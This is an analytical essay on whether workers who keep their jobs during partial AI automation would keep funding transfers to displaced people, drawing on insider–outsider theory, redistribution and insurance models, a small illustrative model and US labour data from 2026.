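# Insiders, Outsiders and Support for Transfers During Partial Automation

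## What partial automation is and why it might erode support for transfers

Partial automation is the period in which machines have replaced a lasting share of workers while many others still have jobs. People without work would live largely on transfers, which are cash payments from the state such as unemployment benefit, social assistance or some form of basic income. People with work would supply much of the tax money. This raises the political question of whether people who still have jobs would keep paying to support a growing minority who cannot find work.

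If automation were complete and hardly anyone had a job, people who needed transfers would make up nearly the whole electorate, and they could vote themselves an income as long as votes still affected policy. During partial automation, they are a minority and depend on the goodwill or self-interest of a majority that earns its own living. Nobody knows whether that stage would last a few years or several decades.

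One pessimistic answer is that support for transfers will fall while most people still have jobs, just as more people start to need them. This reasoning draws heavily on research into European labour markets, which split into secure and insecure parts long before AI became a concern.

### Insiders, outsiders and dualization

An insider is a worker with a secure job. The job is usually permanent and covered by employment protection, the rules that make dismissal slow or costly for employers. An outsider is a working-age person who is unemployed or has an insecure job, such as one with a one-year contract.

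Economists first used the terms "insider" and "outsider" to explain why wages didn't adjust to bring down unemployment in Western Europe, which stayed high through the 1980s. In the textbook account, jobless people would offer to work for less and firms would hire them, but this mostly didn't happen. Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower, whose book on the subject came out in 1988, attributed this to the cost of replacing workers. A firm that replaces an insider has to pay severance, then find and train a newcomer, and the remaining staff may refuse to help someone who got the job by undercutting a colleague.

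Suppose an outsider would do a job for $3,000 a month, and replacing an insider with the outsider would cost the firm $500 a month, spread over the newcomer's likely stay. The insider can then demand up to $3,500 without giving the firm a reason to switch. At the higher wage, the firm also wants fewer workers. Outsiders who would gladly take the job at $3,200 stay unemployed, even if nobody wishes them ill.

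That is a theory of wages and hardly involves transfers. In the 1990s, the economist Gilles Saint-Paul extended it to politics by treating workers with strong bargaining positions as voters who back the rules that keep those positions strong. Political scientists, above all David Rueda, took up the idea in the early 2000s. Rueda argued that insiders and outsiders want different things from government and that parties of the left have reason to side with insiders.

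By then legislation had deepened the division between them. Poltier and Pontusson (2026), in *Public perceptions of non-standard employment and support for inclusive reforms*, describe how this happened. In the 1960s and 1970s, under pressure from unions and voters, many Western European governments passed laws against unfair dismissal and required firms to give notice and compensation for mass layoffs. When unemployment stayed high through the 1980s and early 1990s, later governments tried to create jobs by making fixed-term hiring easier. Workers who already had permanent jobs mostly kept their protection, but many who came after them got contracts without it. This division of a labour market into secure and insecure workers with different rights and benefits is called dualization.

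Poltier and Pontusson think that Rueda and others exaggerated the division between insiders and outsiders, and that it has weakened over the past two decades. Quite a few permanent full-time employees lost their jobs in the crisis of 2008 to 2012, even in countries with strong protection, and many of them seem to have returned to work on less secure contracts. Part-timers with permanent contracts, whom Rueda counted as outsiders, are less likely to become unemployed than permanent full-timers. Between 2007 and 2019, the share of European employees who had held a fixed-term job at some point rose sharply. Many households also contain one insider and one outsider, who share their income.

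These facts make it harder to predict a conflict between the two groups, because the pessimistic argument depends on people staying in their own group. A permanent employee who might be on a temporary contract in three years, or whose partner is on one now, has selfish reasons to care how the state treats outsiders.

### Displaced people as a new kind of outsider

Automation might keep displaced people out of work. This group includes everyone who lacks work because of automation, even those who were never hired. They fit the definition of an outsider, but they would differ from the outsiders of 1990s Europe in ways that both strengthen and weaken the argument that partial automation might erode support for transfers.

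The earlier outsiders were typically part-time and temporary workers, many of them women or immigrants who had entered the labour market after insiders had secured their protections. Governments that wanted to help them usually thought of training for people with few skills. AI does office work, so the people it displaces may include accountants and programmers who have degrees and mortgages and were recently well paid. Secure workers might see more of themselves in a redundant accountant than in a temporary warehouse hand. They might instead assume that someone who earned so well for so long can live off their savings.

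A second difference is that displaced people may have no chance of getting a permanent job again. Temporary workers in the 1990s did jobs that employers needed people to do, and the younger and better educated among them had a fair chance of eventually getting a permanent contract. In the Lindbeck and Snower example, the outsider could at least compete by asking for $3,000 a month when the insider asked for $3,500. If software does the same job for $300 a month, a displaced person can't get hired at any wage they could live on.

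The same change weakens the insider. In the 1988 theory, an insider is safe because replacing them with another person is expensive relative to what the firm would save. If the alternative is software at $300 instead of an outsider at $3,000, the saving far exceeds a swap cost of $500, and employment protection would have to be very strong to make up the gap. Security during partial automation would therefore depend less on the contract and more on whether a machine can do the work. Some people who count as insiders today, by the usual test of a permanent full-time job, may not be secure.

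Automation can also harm people who never had a job to lose. A firm that finds dismissal costly can keep its existing staff and stop recruiting, which hurts whoever would have applied next. Graduates in this position have no redundancy letter as evidence of their loss. They often can't claim unemployment insurance either, since most schemes require a record of past work. Poltier and Pontusson note that such requirements already exclude many people on fixed-term contracts, even though they have some record. No one can say for certain which graduates are displaced, because that would require knowing which of them employers would have hired without the software.

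### Four senses of erosion

Support for transfers can erode in at least four senses. Fewer voters may favour generous transfers (opinion). A displaced person's income on transfers may fall as a share of an employed worker's after-tax income (relative benefit). The benefit may buy less than it used to (real benefit). Or the state may keep the amount the same but give it to fewer people (access).

The four need not change together. The invented figures below describe a country where automation has made the remaining workers a good deal richer over ten years. All sums are in constant prices.

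| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who want higher benefits for people without work | 45% | 50% |
| Monthly after-tax pay of an employed worker | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Monthly benefit of a person who qualifies | $1,600 | $1,920 |
| Relative benefit | 40% | 32% |
| Displaced people who qualify | 80% | 60% |
| Average transfer per displaced person, counting those who get nothing | $1,280 | $1,152 |
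| Displaced people per 100 working-age adults | 5 | 15 |
| Monthly spending per 100 working-age adults | $6,400 | $17,280 |

The real benefit has risen by a fifth for displaced people who qualify, but the relative benefit has fallen from 40% of a worker's income to 32% because wages grew faster. Access has also narrowed, so the average displaced person gets 10% less than before. Opinion has moved in favour of transfers, perhaps because more voters now know someone who needs them. A minister could truthfully announce that spending had nearly tripled and that benefits had never been higher, despite the fall in what the average displaced person gets.

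Of the four, the relative benefit is probably the easiest to erode, because it can fall without anyone deciding to cut it. If benefits rise with prices and wages rise faster than prices, the ratio of benefits to wages drops a little every year. Access can also shrink without a rule change, since a rule that requires a year of past employment excludes more people each year if fewer people get a first job. A cut in the real benefit is harder to hide where the law ties benefits to prices, because somebody has to propose it and vote for it.

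Whether a falling relative benefit is bad is a separate question. Someone could reasonably hold that a displaced person whose real income is rising has nothing to complain about, especially if automation makes many goods cheap. But housing in desirable places tends to go to the highest bidders, so access to it depends on relative income.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for erosion runs as follows.

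1. Automation removes some people from work for good, while other workers stay secure.
2. The more displaced people there are, the less it pays secure workers to give to each of them.
3. Secure workers act on that interest.
4. Secure workers and their allies hold power until displaced people are a majority.

Conclusion: transfers per displaced person fall before automation is complete.

Premise 1 contains two claims, that machines displace some workers and that a large group of others are safe, or believe they are, and can treat displacement as something that happens to other people. The second claim is as essential as the first. Workers who think their own jobs may go next have a reason to want generous benefits, because they may need them. Even if machines replaced tens of millions of people, the premise would be false if everyone still employed felt exposed.

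Premise 2 rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose every adult who isn't displaced has a job and workers alone pay for transfers. When 5 adults in 100 are displaced, giving each of them an extra $100 a month costs each worker about $5. At 20 in 100 it costs each worker $25, and at 50 in 100 it costs the full $100. The same increase in transfers therefore costs each worker more as more people need it. But this assumes that the money comes out of wages, and during partial automation much of the new income may go to people who own the machines. If the state can tax those owners, the cost to a secure worker might hardly rise.

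The psychological claim that secure workers act on their interest (premise 3) is doubtful as a general description of voters. Many people support benefits they never expect to draw, some out of sympathy or party loyalty. Support also depends heavily on deservingness, the public's judgement of whether a group ought to receive help. But the premise requires only that enough secure workers mind the rising cost to shift the balance of votes.

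Premise 4 is about power, and it needs the words "and their allies" because insiders alone are not a majority of working-age people in most countries. Poltier and Pontusson used a survey of 15 European countries from the spring of 2025 to measure how large a group insiders are. Permanent full-time employees make up far more than half of people with jobs in every country except Britain, Greece and Ireland, where they are about half. But if we also count everyone of working age who is unemployed, studying, looking after a home or otherwise out of the labour force, insiders are a majority only in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, even with permanent part-timers on their side.

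So in most of these countries the pivotal voter, whose choice decides the majority, may well not be an insider even now. Insiders do have advantages that a headcount leaves out. They are more likely than outsiders to be eligible to vote and to turn out, many students expect to join them soon, and many pensioners used to be insiders and may still think like them. But I am less sure than the premise requires that pensioners would side with secure workers on this issue, because they live on public money themselves and might see displaced people either as fellow claimants or as rivals for the same budget.

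The premises also don't fully establish the conclusion. Premise 2 describes the effect of a growing number of displaced people, with everything else held constant. If secure workers become much richer in the meantime, they could give each displaced person a smaller share of their pay and still give more dollars. The four premises therefore support a fall in the relative benefit fairly directly, but a fall in the real benefit also requires the number of claimants to grow faster than the income of the people who pay. Since displaced people would hold a majority at the end, even a proponent should expect transfers to recover eventually, with the worst years somewhere in the middle.

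### The US labour market in late 2026

The headline figures show no sign that automation is already removing Americans from work for good. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0% and the number of payroll jobs fell by only 6,000, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), a summary of the official release. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. The unemployment rate is the lowest since January 2025, as Berger notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), and 80.7% of people in their prime working years have a job.

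The hiring figures look worse than the unemployment rate. Analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs in November, but the economy lost jobs, and revisions took another 78,000 off the totals for September and October. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. The official rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out displaced workers who stop looking. Economists disagree about whether this is happening. Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking, and Carl Weinberg, quoted by Rainey, thinks the economy is "either at or very near full employment" and short of people to hire.

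Long-term unemployment is a better indicator of lasting displacement. Blake (2026) reports in *Number of Americans unemployed for 6 months has surged ahead of midterms* that about 1.9 million Americans had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks in September, compared with roughly 1.1 million in 2023. That is a large rise for a period of low unemployment. But being out of work for half a year is still very different from never working again, and the figure doesn't indicate why these people can't find jobs.

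The most direct evidence on office work comes from a report that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, published in November 2026 with RAISE US, a new nonprofit that funds retraining. A Democratic former commerce secretary and a Republican former governor founded RAISE US, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path of white-collar employment to the present and compared it with the actual number. There were about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million projected (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has dropped by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

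According to the researchers, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", as one would expect if firms kept their staff and used software for work that new recruits would otherwise have done. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. But the researchers name AI only as a possible cause of the 1.5 million missing workers. High interest rates and the end of the hiring spree that followed the pandemic may each explain part of the gap.

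The timing also gives some reason for caution. By February 2026, finance, information and business services had been losing jobs for three years, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the start of the decline to well before AI threatened office work on any scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that professional and business services gained jobs again in October.

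The evidence on graduates is similarly mixed. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that new graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as hard as in a major recession, and that generative AI is responsible. But young graduates in general have been finding work more slowly for decades. A study by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cited by the education advocacy group All4Ed (2026), found that this trend began before both AI and the pandemic. AI may have suddenly worsened an old problem for computer science graduates.

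Even on the most generous reading, the 1.5 million missing jobs are less than 1% of the US labour force, which is about 172 million, given 6.9 million unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Many of the people who would have held those jobs are presumably working elsewhere for less money than they had hoped, so they are not displaced in the sense of having no work. Secure workers have also not yet had the gains they had in the invented country above. Rainey puts hourly wage growth at 3% over the year and inflation at 3.7%, so average hourly pay bought slightly less than it had a year before.

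The public is already more optimistic about AI's effect on growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by 30 points. Some policy thinkers already disagree about the remedy. Irwin and Brown cite Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants the government to spend the proceeds of AI on jobs in care, teaching and public services instead of relying on payments to people who have lost their jobs.

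## How much an employed worker would pay to support people without work

Premise 2 was that secure workers have less reason to support each displaced person as the number of displaced people grows. Whether this is true depends on why they would pay for transfers. Leaving sympathy aside for now, a worker can gain from transfers by getting back more than they pay in tax, or by having something to live on if they lose their job.

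### Transfers as redistribution

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) is the source of the standard model of transfers as redistribution. Everyone pays the same percentage of their earnings in tax, and the state returns the money in equal amounts to everyone, including people who don't work, so the transfer is in effect a UBI. Anyone who earns less than the mean gains. Suppose three voters earn 20, 40 and 120, so the mean is 60. A 30% tax funds a transfer of 18 to each voter. The middle voter pays 12 and gains a net 6, while the top earner pays 36 and loses a net 18.

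Under majority rule, the voter with the median income decides how much to tax and redistribute. Higher taxes make people work less, which leaves less to share, so this voter stops raising the tax when lost earnings would outweigh the gain from redistribution. Meltzer and Richard conclude that transfers grow when mean income rises relative to the median. They think the spread of the vote to poorer people also increased transfers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, because it made the median voter poorer.

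In this model, transfers become a worse deal for someone with a job as more people are displaced. If every worker earns 100 and 10% of adults earn nothing, mean income is 90, so a worker who pays 10 in tax gets 9 back. With 30% out of work, the worker gets 7 back. A worker who earns the average wage wants no transfers in either case.

But displaced people also vote, and they move the median voter down the pay scale. Among 100 voters, if 10 are displaced, the median voter earns more than about 40 of the 90 workers. If 30 are displaced, the median voter earns more than only about 20 of the 70 workers, and is more likely to gain from transfers. Meltzer and Richard reason similarly about pensioners, whose growing numbers they compare to an extension of the right to vote. If the deciding voter has no job, the model gives the highest transfer that taxes can pay for.

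So even a purely selfish electorate could support larger transfers as automation spreads, provided that displaced people vote and that pay is unequal enough for the median voter to earn less than the mean. However, the evidence for Meltzer and Richard's model is weak. It implies that more unequal countries should redistribute more, but among rich democracies they tend to redistribute less. The model also leaves out capital and uncertainty, both of which matter a great deal during partial automation.

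### Transfers as insurance

*Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (Moene and Wallerstein, 2001) models three groups of voters. Some people are permanently outside the labour market and live on transfers alone, ordinary wage earners move in and out of work, and high earners face no risk of losing their jobs. The deciding voter is a wage earner who has a job but may lose it, and who pays for benefits to people without work because he or she may need them too.

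Moene and Wallerstein assume that people buy more insurance as they get richer. Suppose that the typical worker's pay falls and top pay rises, while the mean stays the same. High earners then pay more of the tax, so benefits cost the typical worker less, but that worker also has less money to spend on insurance. If the benefits go only to people without earnings, the loss of income outweighs the lower cost, and the worker wants lower benefits. If the benefits go to people with jobs, the worker wants higher ones, as in Meltzer and Richard's model. If automation holds down ordinary pay while top pay rises, workers might therefore ask for more redistribution to themselves and less to people without jobs.

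Data from 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995 fit this prediction. Moene and Wallerstein compared wage inequality with public spending on insurance against lost income, such as sickness, disability and unemployment benefits. A rise of one standard deviation in inequality went with a fall in spending of 0.8% of GDP within five years and 3.3% in the long run. But they had only 50 observations, and they deliberately did not control for union strength because they considered unions a main cause of equal pay. Strong unions may also win generous benefits directly, in which case these figures would overstate the effect of equal pay.

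Their equations also contain the mechanism behind premise 2, although they studied inequality and held the number of jobless people constant. The worker's choice depends on the ratio of employed to jobless people, and a given benefit costs each worker more as that ratio falls. Permanently jobless people therefore raise the price of insurance without raising the worker's own risk of needing it.

A worker can also find a new job and still be much worse off. *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences* (Iversen and Soskice, 2001) accounts for this by dividing skills into general ones, which any firm will pay for, and specific ones, which only one firm or industry can use. Someone with specific skills who loses a job may have to take work that uses only their general skills and pays less. If two people have the same expected income, the one whose income depends more on specific skills should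 therefore want higher transfers.

Iversen and Soskice tested this with 1996 and 1997 surveys of attitudes in 11 rich democracies toward spending on unemployment benefits, health care, pensions and declining industries. They measured how specific people's skills were partly from the official classification of occupations and partly from how hard people thought it would be to find another acceptable job. An increase of one standard deviation in skill specificity was associated with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in support for spending, and the association was positive in every country.

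AI may make general skills protect workers less than they did in the 1990s. An accountant can move to another firm because many firms need accounts. But if all of those firms buy the same software to do their accounts, none of them will pay for the accountant's skill, even though it is as portable as before. Workers in this position would have as much reason to want insurance as a machinist whose trade exists in only one factory.

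In the same surveys, Iversen and Soskice found that support for social spending falls as income rises, and that this effect is about as large as the effect of skills. This weakens the case that richer people want more insurance, but it doesn't refute Moene and Wallerstein, who had pointed out that low-paid people may want more insurance because they usually face a higher risk of losing their income. It does suggest that well-paid people won't demand generous transfers unless they feel at risk themselves.

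Employed workers who feel at risk of losing their jobs may strongly demand transfers to people without work. Thewissen and Rueda (2017), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, argue that the risk of automation should affect the views of well-paid people most, because they have more to lose. Using surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, they found that people in routine jobs, which computers can take over most easily, wanted more redistribution.

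### Whether the people at risk are also poor

Support for transfers depends on how many badly paid workers are also at risk of losing their jobs. Suppose that 40 workers in 100 are badly paid and 40 are likely to lose their jobs. If these are the same people, only 40 have a selfish reason to favour transfers. If no badly paid worker is at risk, 80 do. In *Insecure Alliances*, Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012) found that fewer people supported the welfare state, and opinion was more polarised, where the poor and the insecure were mostly the same people. They found this pattern in attitudes to unemployment insurance across countries and to different social programmes within the United States.

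The effect of automation on support would then depend heavily on whom it threatens. If AI endangers well-paid office workers while low-paid carers and cleaners stay safe, both groups have a reason to want transfers, though not necessarily the same transfers. If firms respond mainly by not hiring young people, the people at greatest risk will also have the lowest incomes, and the coalition for transfers will be narrower.

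### A small model of the worker's choice

A simple model, invented for illustration, combines these pieces. It resembles a special case of Moene and Wallerstein's model in which wages are equal and taxation has no economic cost.

A share *u* of adults is out of work for good. Everyone else has a job that pays *w*, and taxes on capital bring in *c* per adult. An employed voter expects to join the displaced with probability *p*. The voter chooses an income *b* for each displaced person and an income *x*, after taxes and transfers, for each worker. Between them, the two groups can receive only what wages and capital taxes provide:

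(1 − u)x + ub = (1 − u)w + c

The voter may end up with either income, and so wants to make expected utility as high as possible:

(1 − p) log x + p log b

The logarithm means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. At the best split, moving a dollar from one group to the other would no longer help the voter, which happens when p/(ub) = (1 − p)/[(1 − u)x]. Rearranging this gives the relative benefit:

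b/x = [p/(1 − p)] / [u/(1 − u)]

The top of the fraction is the voter's odds of being displaced later, and the bottom is the odds that a randomly chosen adult is displaced now. If the voter faces the same odds as everyone else, they want displaced people to have as much as workers. If the voter is safer than that, they want displaced people to have less. Putting the ratio back into the budget gives the benefit itself:

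b = p[(1 − u)w + c]/u

Without capital taxes, each worker keeps (1 − *p*)w, so the voter wants a tax rate of *p*. A worker who sees a 5% chance of displacement wants a 5% tax, whether 10% or 30% of adults need the money.

The table gives the results for a wage of 100. Risk aversion of 1 is the logarithmic case, and a higher number means the voter cares more about avoiding a very low income.

| Out of work (u) | Voter's own risk (p) | Capital taxes per adult (c) | Risk aversion | Benefit (b) | Worker's income (x) | Relative benefit |
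|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 1 | 45 | 95 | 47% |
| 30% | 5% | 0 | 1 | 12 | 95 | 12% |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 30% | 5% | 50 | 1 | 20 | 163 | 12% |
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 2 | 64 | 93 | 69% |
| 30% | 5% | 0 | 2 | 30 | 87 | 35% |

The benefit falls by about three quarters between the first two rows, although the voter's view of what displaced people deserve and the tax rate of 5% of wages stay the same. The main reason is that the number of claimants triples. The cash budget also shrinks, from 450 to 350 per 100 adults, because fewer people earn wages.

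In the third row, just as many people are out of work, but the voter feels as exposed as the average adult and wants full equality. Smaller increases in perceived risk would also raise the benefit the voter wants. When 30% of adults are out of work, the voter's own risk would have to rise from 5% to about 17% to keep the relative benefit at its original 47%.

Higher wages can't restore the relative benefit, because the voter still wants to hand over the same share of income. Restoring the real benefit would take a lot of wage growth. With 30% out of work and the voter's risk still at 5%, wages would have to rise to about 386 before displaced people got 45 again.

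Capital taxes also don't change how the voter divides the money. In the fourth row the state collects 50 for every adult, but the benefit rises only from 12 to 20. Workers get most of the new revenue and end up with 163, far more than their wage. An equal payment of 50 to every adult would leave displaced people with 50 and workers with 150. Assuming governments could collect such taxes, displaced people would therefore do much better with an equal payment fixed in advance by law than if secure workers divided the revenue each year.

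The logarithmic case probably exaggerates the fall. Moene and Wallerstein assume a risk aversion above 1, because empirical estimates have consistently come out there. For any risk aversion *g*, the relative benefit is

b/x = {[p/(1 − p)] / [u/(1 − u)]}^(1/g)

With *g* at 2, this is the square root of the earlier ratio, which gives 0.35 instead of 0.12 when 30% of adults are out of work. The tax the voter accepts now rises from about 7% of wages when 10% are out of work to about 13% when 30% are. The benefit still falls by more than half, from 64 to 30, though the percentage drop is smaller than with less cautious voters.

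### Why the voter's risk might rise or stay low

The number of displaced people and the risk to workers are partly linked. Suppose displacement will rise from 10 to 30 of every 100 adults, and everyone newly displaced has a job today. Then 20 of the 90 current workers will lose their jobs, an average risk of 22%, so the workers can't all be right if each estimates their own risk at 5%.

A majority could still be right. If 60 of the workers face a 5% risk of losing their jobs, 3 of them will lose them. The other 17 losses will be among the remaining 30 workers, more than half of that group. Premise 2 is strongest when automation poses a severe risk to a minority and little risk to most workers.

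Hiring freezes can widen the gap between the two figures. If older workers retire and firms don't replace them, the share of adults without work rises even though nobody loses a job. Each young person who never gets hired makes transfers more expensive for workers, but workers learn little from it about their own prospects. If workers acted only from self-interest, they would therefore support people displaced this way less than people displaced in any other way.

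The voter's risk also depends on how much further automation will go. When 30% of adults are already displaced, a further rise to 60% would displace 30 of every 70 remaining workers, an average risk of 43%. Workers who expected this would have strong reason to want generous benefits. If automation stalled at 30%, the remaining workers would be safe and would want to pay almost nothing. A long plateau could therefore be worse for displaced people than rapid progress towards full automation, even though it would leave far fewer people out of work.

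Permanent displacement, by contrast, raises the tax an employed worker would accept. In Moene and Wallerstein's model, the weight the worker gives to life without a job is the yearly rate of job loss divided by the sum of that rate, the rate at which jobless people find work and the worker's discount rate. With a 1% rate of job loss, a 5% discount rate and jobless people finding work at a rate of 50% a year, the weight is 1/56, or just under 2%. It rises to 1/6, or about 17%, if they never find work again. This weight corresponds to *p* in the small model, so a worker facing the same yearly risk of job loss would accept a tax about nine times as high if displacement were permanent.

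This is a serious problem for the pessimistic argument, because the feature that makes displaced people expensive to support also makes insurance against joining them more valuable. This insurance matters less to older workers, who have fewer years at risk. Moene and Wallerstein suggest adjusting the discount rate for the voter's remaining lifetime. Applying their adjustment to someone who will retire in ten years lowers the weight from 17% to about 7%. All these figures rest on the assumption that workers judge the danger correctly, but their votes depend on the danger they perceive.

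### What the small model leaves out

Altruism would raise the benefit, and by more as displacement spread. Suppose the voter gives 90% of the weight to their own prospects and 10% to the average welfare of all adults. In the logarithmic case without capital taxes, the benefit is then about 50 instead of 45 when the share out of work is 10%, and about 17.5 instead of 12 when it is 30%. This assumes that the voter cares about every displaced person equally, however many there are and whatever the voter thinks of them.

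Families give secure workers further reasons to pay. If two partners each face an independent 5% risk of losing their job, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. But the partner who still works can support the other, which makes a public benefit less urgent. Natili and Negri (2022) stress in *Disentangling (new) labour market divides* that families differ in how much help they can give. People who rely on relatives for money may also lose some independence.

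Parents may also want insurance for their children. Sinn (1996), in *Social Insurance, Incentives, and Risk Taking*, describes redistributive taxes as insurance that parents can't buy privately, because private insurance comes too late in life to cover the same risks. A 55-year-old worker with a safe job, whose daughter can't find her first job, may want much higher transfers than the worker's own risk would justify. This motive could matter a lot if automation mainly keeps young people out of work, the case in which the small model predicts the least support for transfers.

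Savings reduce the demand for public insurance. Moene and Wallerstein call the omission of private alternatives the largest theoretical gap in their approach. Savings worth six months' pay will cover an ordinary spell of unemployment, but few workers can save enough to replace twenty years of wages. Workers who own a lot of shares may be an exception, since the automation that took their jobs could also raise the value of their investments. They would need transfers less and have a reason to oppose taxes on capital.

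In the logarithmic case without capital taxes, workers who face the same risk want the same tax rate, whatever they earn. A low-paid worker pays less for the insurance but can also afford less of it, and the two effects cancel out. When risk aversion is higher than in the logarithmic case, better-paid workers want a higher rate than low-paid workers at the same risk.

The model also ignores how taxes and benefits affect work. High taxes might lead some remaining workers to work less, which would lower revenue and the benefit a selfish voter would choose. According to the formula, a voter who feels more at risk than the average adult would want displaced people to have more than workers, but no government could keep that up for long because workers would quit. Benefits might reduce employment less than they do today, since displaced people would have no jobs to turn down. But if automation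 also lowered pay in the remaining jobs, voters might cut benefits to keep those jobs attractive. Moene and Wallerstein take this mechanism from earlier research on American welfare.

Finally, the voter in the model chooses a benefit once and can rely on receiving it, but real voters choose again at every election. A worker who pays for generous transfers today and loses their job in ten years will depend on the people still employed then, who may feel safe in their own jobs. Without some assurance that the benefit will last, paying for it now is poor insurance, however large the risk. Existing transfers may be harder to cut than this suggests. *The Dynamics of Government* (Hassler, Krusell and colleagues, 2003) models voters who look ahead and vote repeatedly, and finds that redistribution tends to persist too long. That would be a flaw in an ordinary economy, but during partial automation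 it would give workers more reason to expect that the benefits they pay for will still exist when they need them.

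## What secure workers in divided labour markets want

In the models of the last section, a worker who feels safe wants to pay little to support people without jobs. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that real workers behave this way. Western Europe provides a long test of this premise, because permanent employees there have lived alongside large numbers of temporary and unemployed workers since the 1980s.

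The pessimistic argument holds only if many insiders prefer lower transfers, or at least refuse to pay for more claimants. Finding that insiders want less for outsiders than outsiders want for themselves would not be enough, because if 60% of insiders and 80% of outsiders favour higher benefits, a large majority still favours them.

### Rueda's theory

Rueda (2005) argues in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* that unemployment hardly threatens insiders, because firms shed outsiders first when business is bad. Insiders therefore mainly want the state to keep dismissal difficult. Outsiders don't benefit directly from such rules and may be harmed by them, since employers who can't easily dismiss people will hesitate to hire. Outsiders want the government to spend on unemployment benefits and on job programmes such as training and subsidised work.

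Insiders have two reasons to resist this spending. Their taxes help pay for it, and successful training turns outsiders into competitors who may work for less. The worry about competition applies more to training than to cash. Rueda concedes that labour market spending can also protect insiders' wages by making outsiders search less hard for work. Displaced people couldn't compete for insiders' jobs, so neither effect would matter much in their case, and the tax would be insiders' main reason to resist.

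The theory predicts conflict over only some of what the state provides. Both groups use health care and education, so both should support them. There was also little conflict over unemployment benefits before strict employment protection spread in the early 1970s, because ordinary employees could still lose their jobs and wanted good benefits for themselves.

On this account, social democratic parties side with insiders because insiders are their core voters. The account predicts that a left-wing government will make dismissal harder but spend no more on benefits and job programmes than a conservative government, whose better-off supporters dislike the taxes that fund them.

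### The survey of 1996

Rueda first looked at opinion using a Eurobarometer survey of European countries from February to April 1996, and presented the results as an illustration, not a systematic test. The insiders were people with permanent full-time jobs, plus part-time and temporary workers who didn't want a full-time or permanent job. The outsiders were unemployed people, students, and part-time and temporary workers who did want a full-time or permanent job. Rueda included students because they couldn't be sure of finding work and some had probably stayed in education for lack of a job. Managers and self-employed people formed a third group.

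Outsiders were more likely than insiders to agree that the government should guarantee training or a job to all young people leaving school. They were also more likely to agree that they would pay more tax if they were sure the money would create new jobs. Both differences were statistically significant.

But the gaps were modest. Agreement was scored as 10 and disagreement as 0, so the averages imply that between 72% and 86% of each of the three groups supported the guarantee for young people, and between 40% and 54% supported the tax. Insiders were therefore at most 14 percentage points behind outsiders on either question. Counting students as outsiders may also have widened the gap on the guarantee, because students had an obvious stake in a promise to school leavers.

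Neither question was about cash. The 1996 survey had no questions on unemployment benefits, so Rueda relied on a 2001 study by Boeri, Börsch-Supan and Tabellini for these. They found that outsiders would accept higher taxes for more unemployment insurance, while insiders and the better-off apparently would not. That result fits premise 3 better than anything in the survey.

The evidence on job protection has a different weakness. Insiders were the most likely to call security very important in choosing a job, and Rueda took this as a sign that they wanted employment protection. Poltier and Pontusson object that the answer is a poor measure of support for a policy. Someone can want a secure job without having a view on dismissal law.

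### What left-wing governments did

Rueda's main test used policy data from 16 rich countries between 1973 and 1995, with spending figures starting in 1980. Rueda found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing governments in spending on unemployment benefits or job programmes, after accounting for unemployment, economic growth, public debt, union membership and several other influences.

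Left-wing governments raised employment protection, measured each year as the months' pay a blue-collar worker with ten years' service would receive if dismissed through no fault of their own. A change from a right-wing to a left-wing government added about 0.15 months' pay at once and 4.1 months' in the long run.

The long-run figure is sensitive to how much of any change in severance pay carries over to the next year. The model's estimate is 96.4%, which makes the long-run effect about 28 times as large as the first year's. If only 93% carried over, which is well within the margin of error, the long-run effect would be 2.1 months. The effect on severance pay also disappeared when Rueda measured party positions from manifestos instead of expert judgements. With that measure, left-wing governments spent very slightly more on unemployment benefits.

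Even if the results are right, they are weak evidence on whether insiders wanted lower transfers. Left and right might spend the same because insiders hold the left back, or because unemployment benefits are too popular for either side to risk cutting. Rueda's 2007 book gives clearer evidence. As Poltier and Pontusson summarise it, left-wing governments between 1980 and 1998 spent less than others on labour market policy in countries where employment protection was high. One would expect this if safe insiders had stopped caring about benefits.

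Rueda also reports that insiders want far more labour market spending as soon as they feel vulnerable to unemployment, and that left-wing governments are more likely to provide it only then. This supports premise 3, because insiders seem to respond to their own risk. But it also means that the pessimistic argument depends heavily on premise 1, especially on insiders feeling safe from automation.

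### Who counts as an outsider

A permanent contract doesn't make everyone equally safe. In France in 2011, unemployment was about 15% among sales workers and 4% among technicians, according to figures used in *Preferences for Employment Protection and the Insider-Outsider Divide* (Guillaud and Marx, 2013). A sales assistant with a permanent contract is an insider by Rueda's definition, but has good reason to worry about unemployment.

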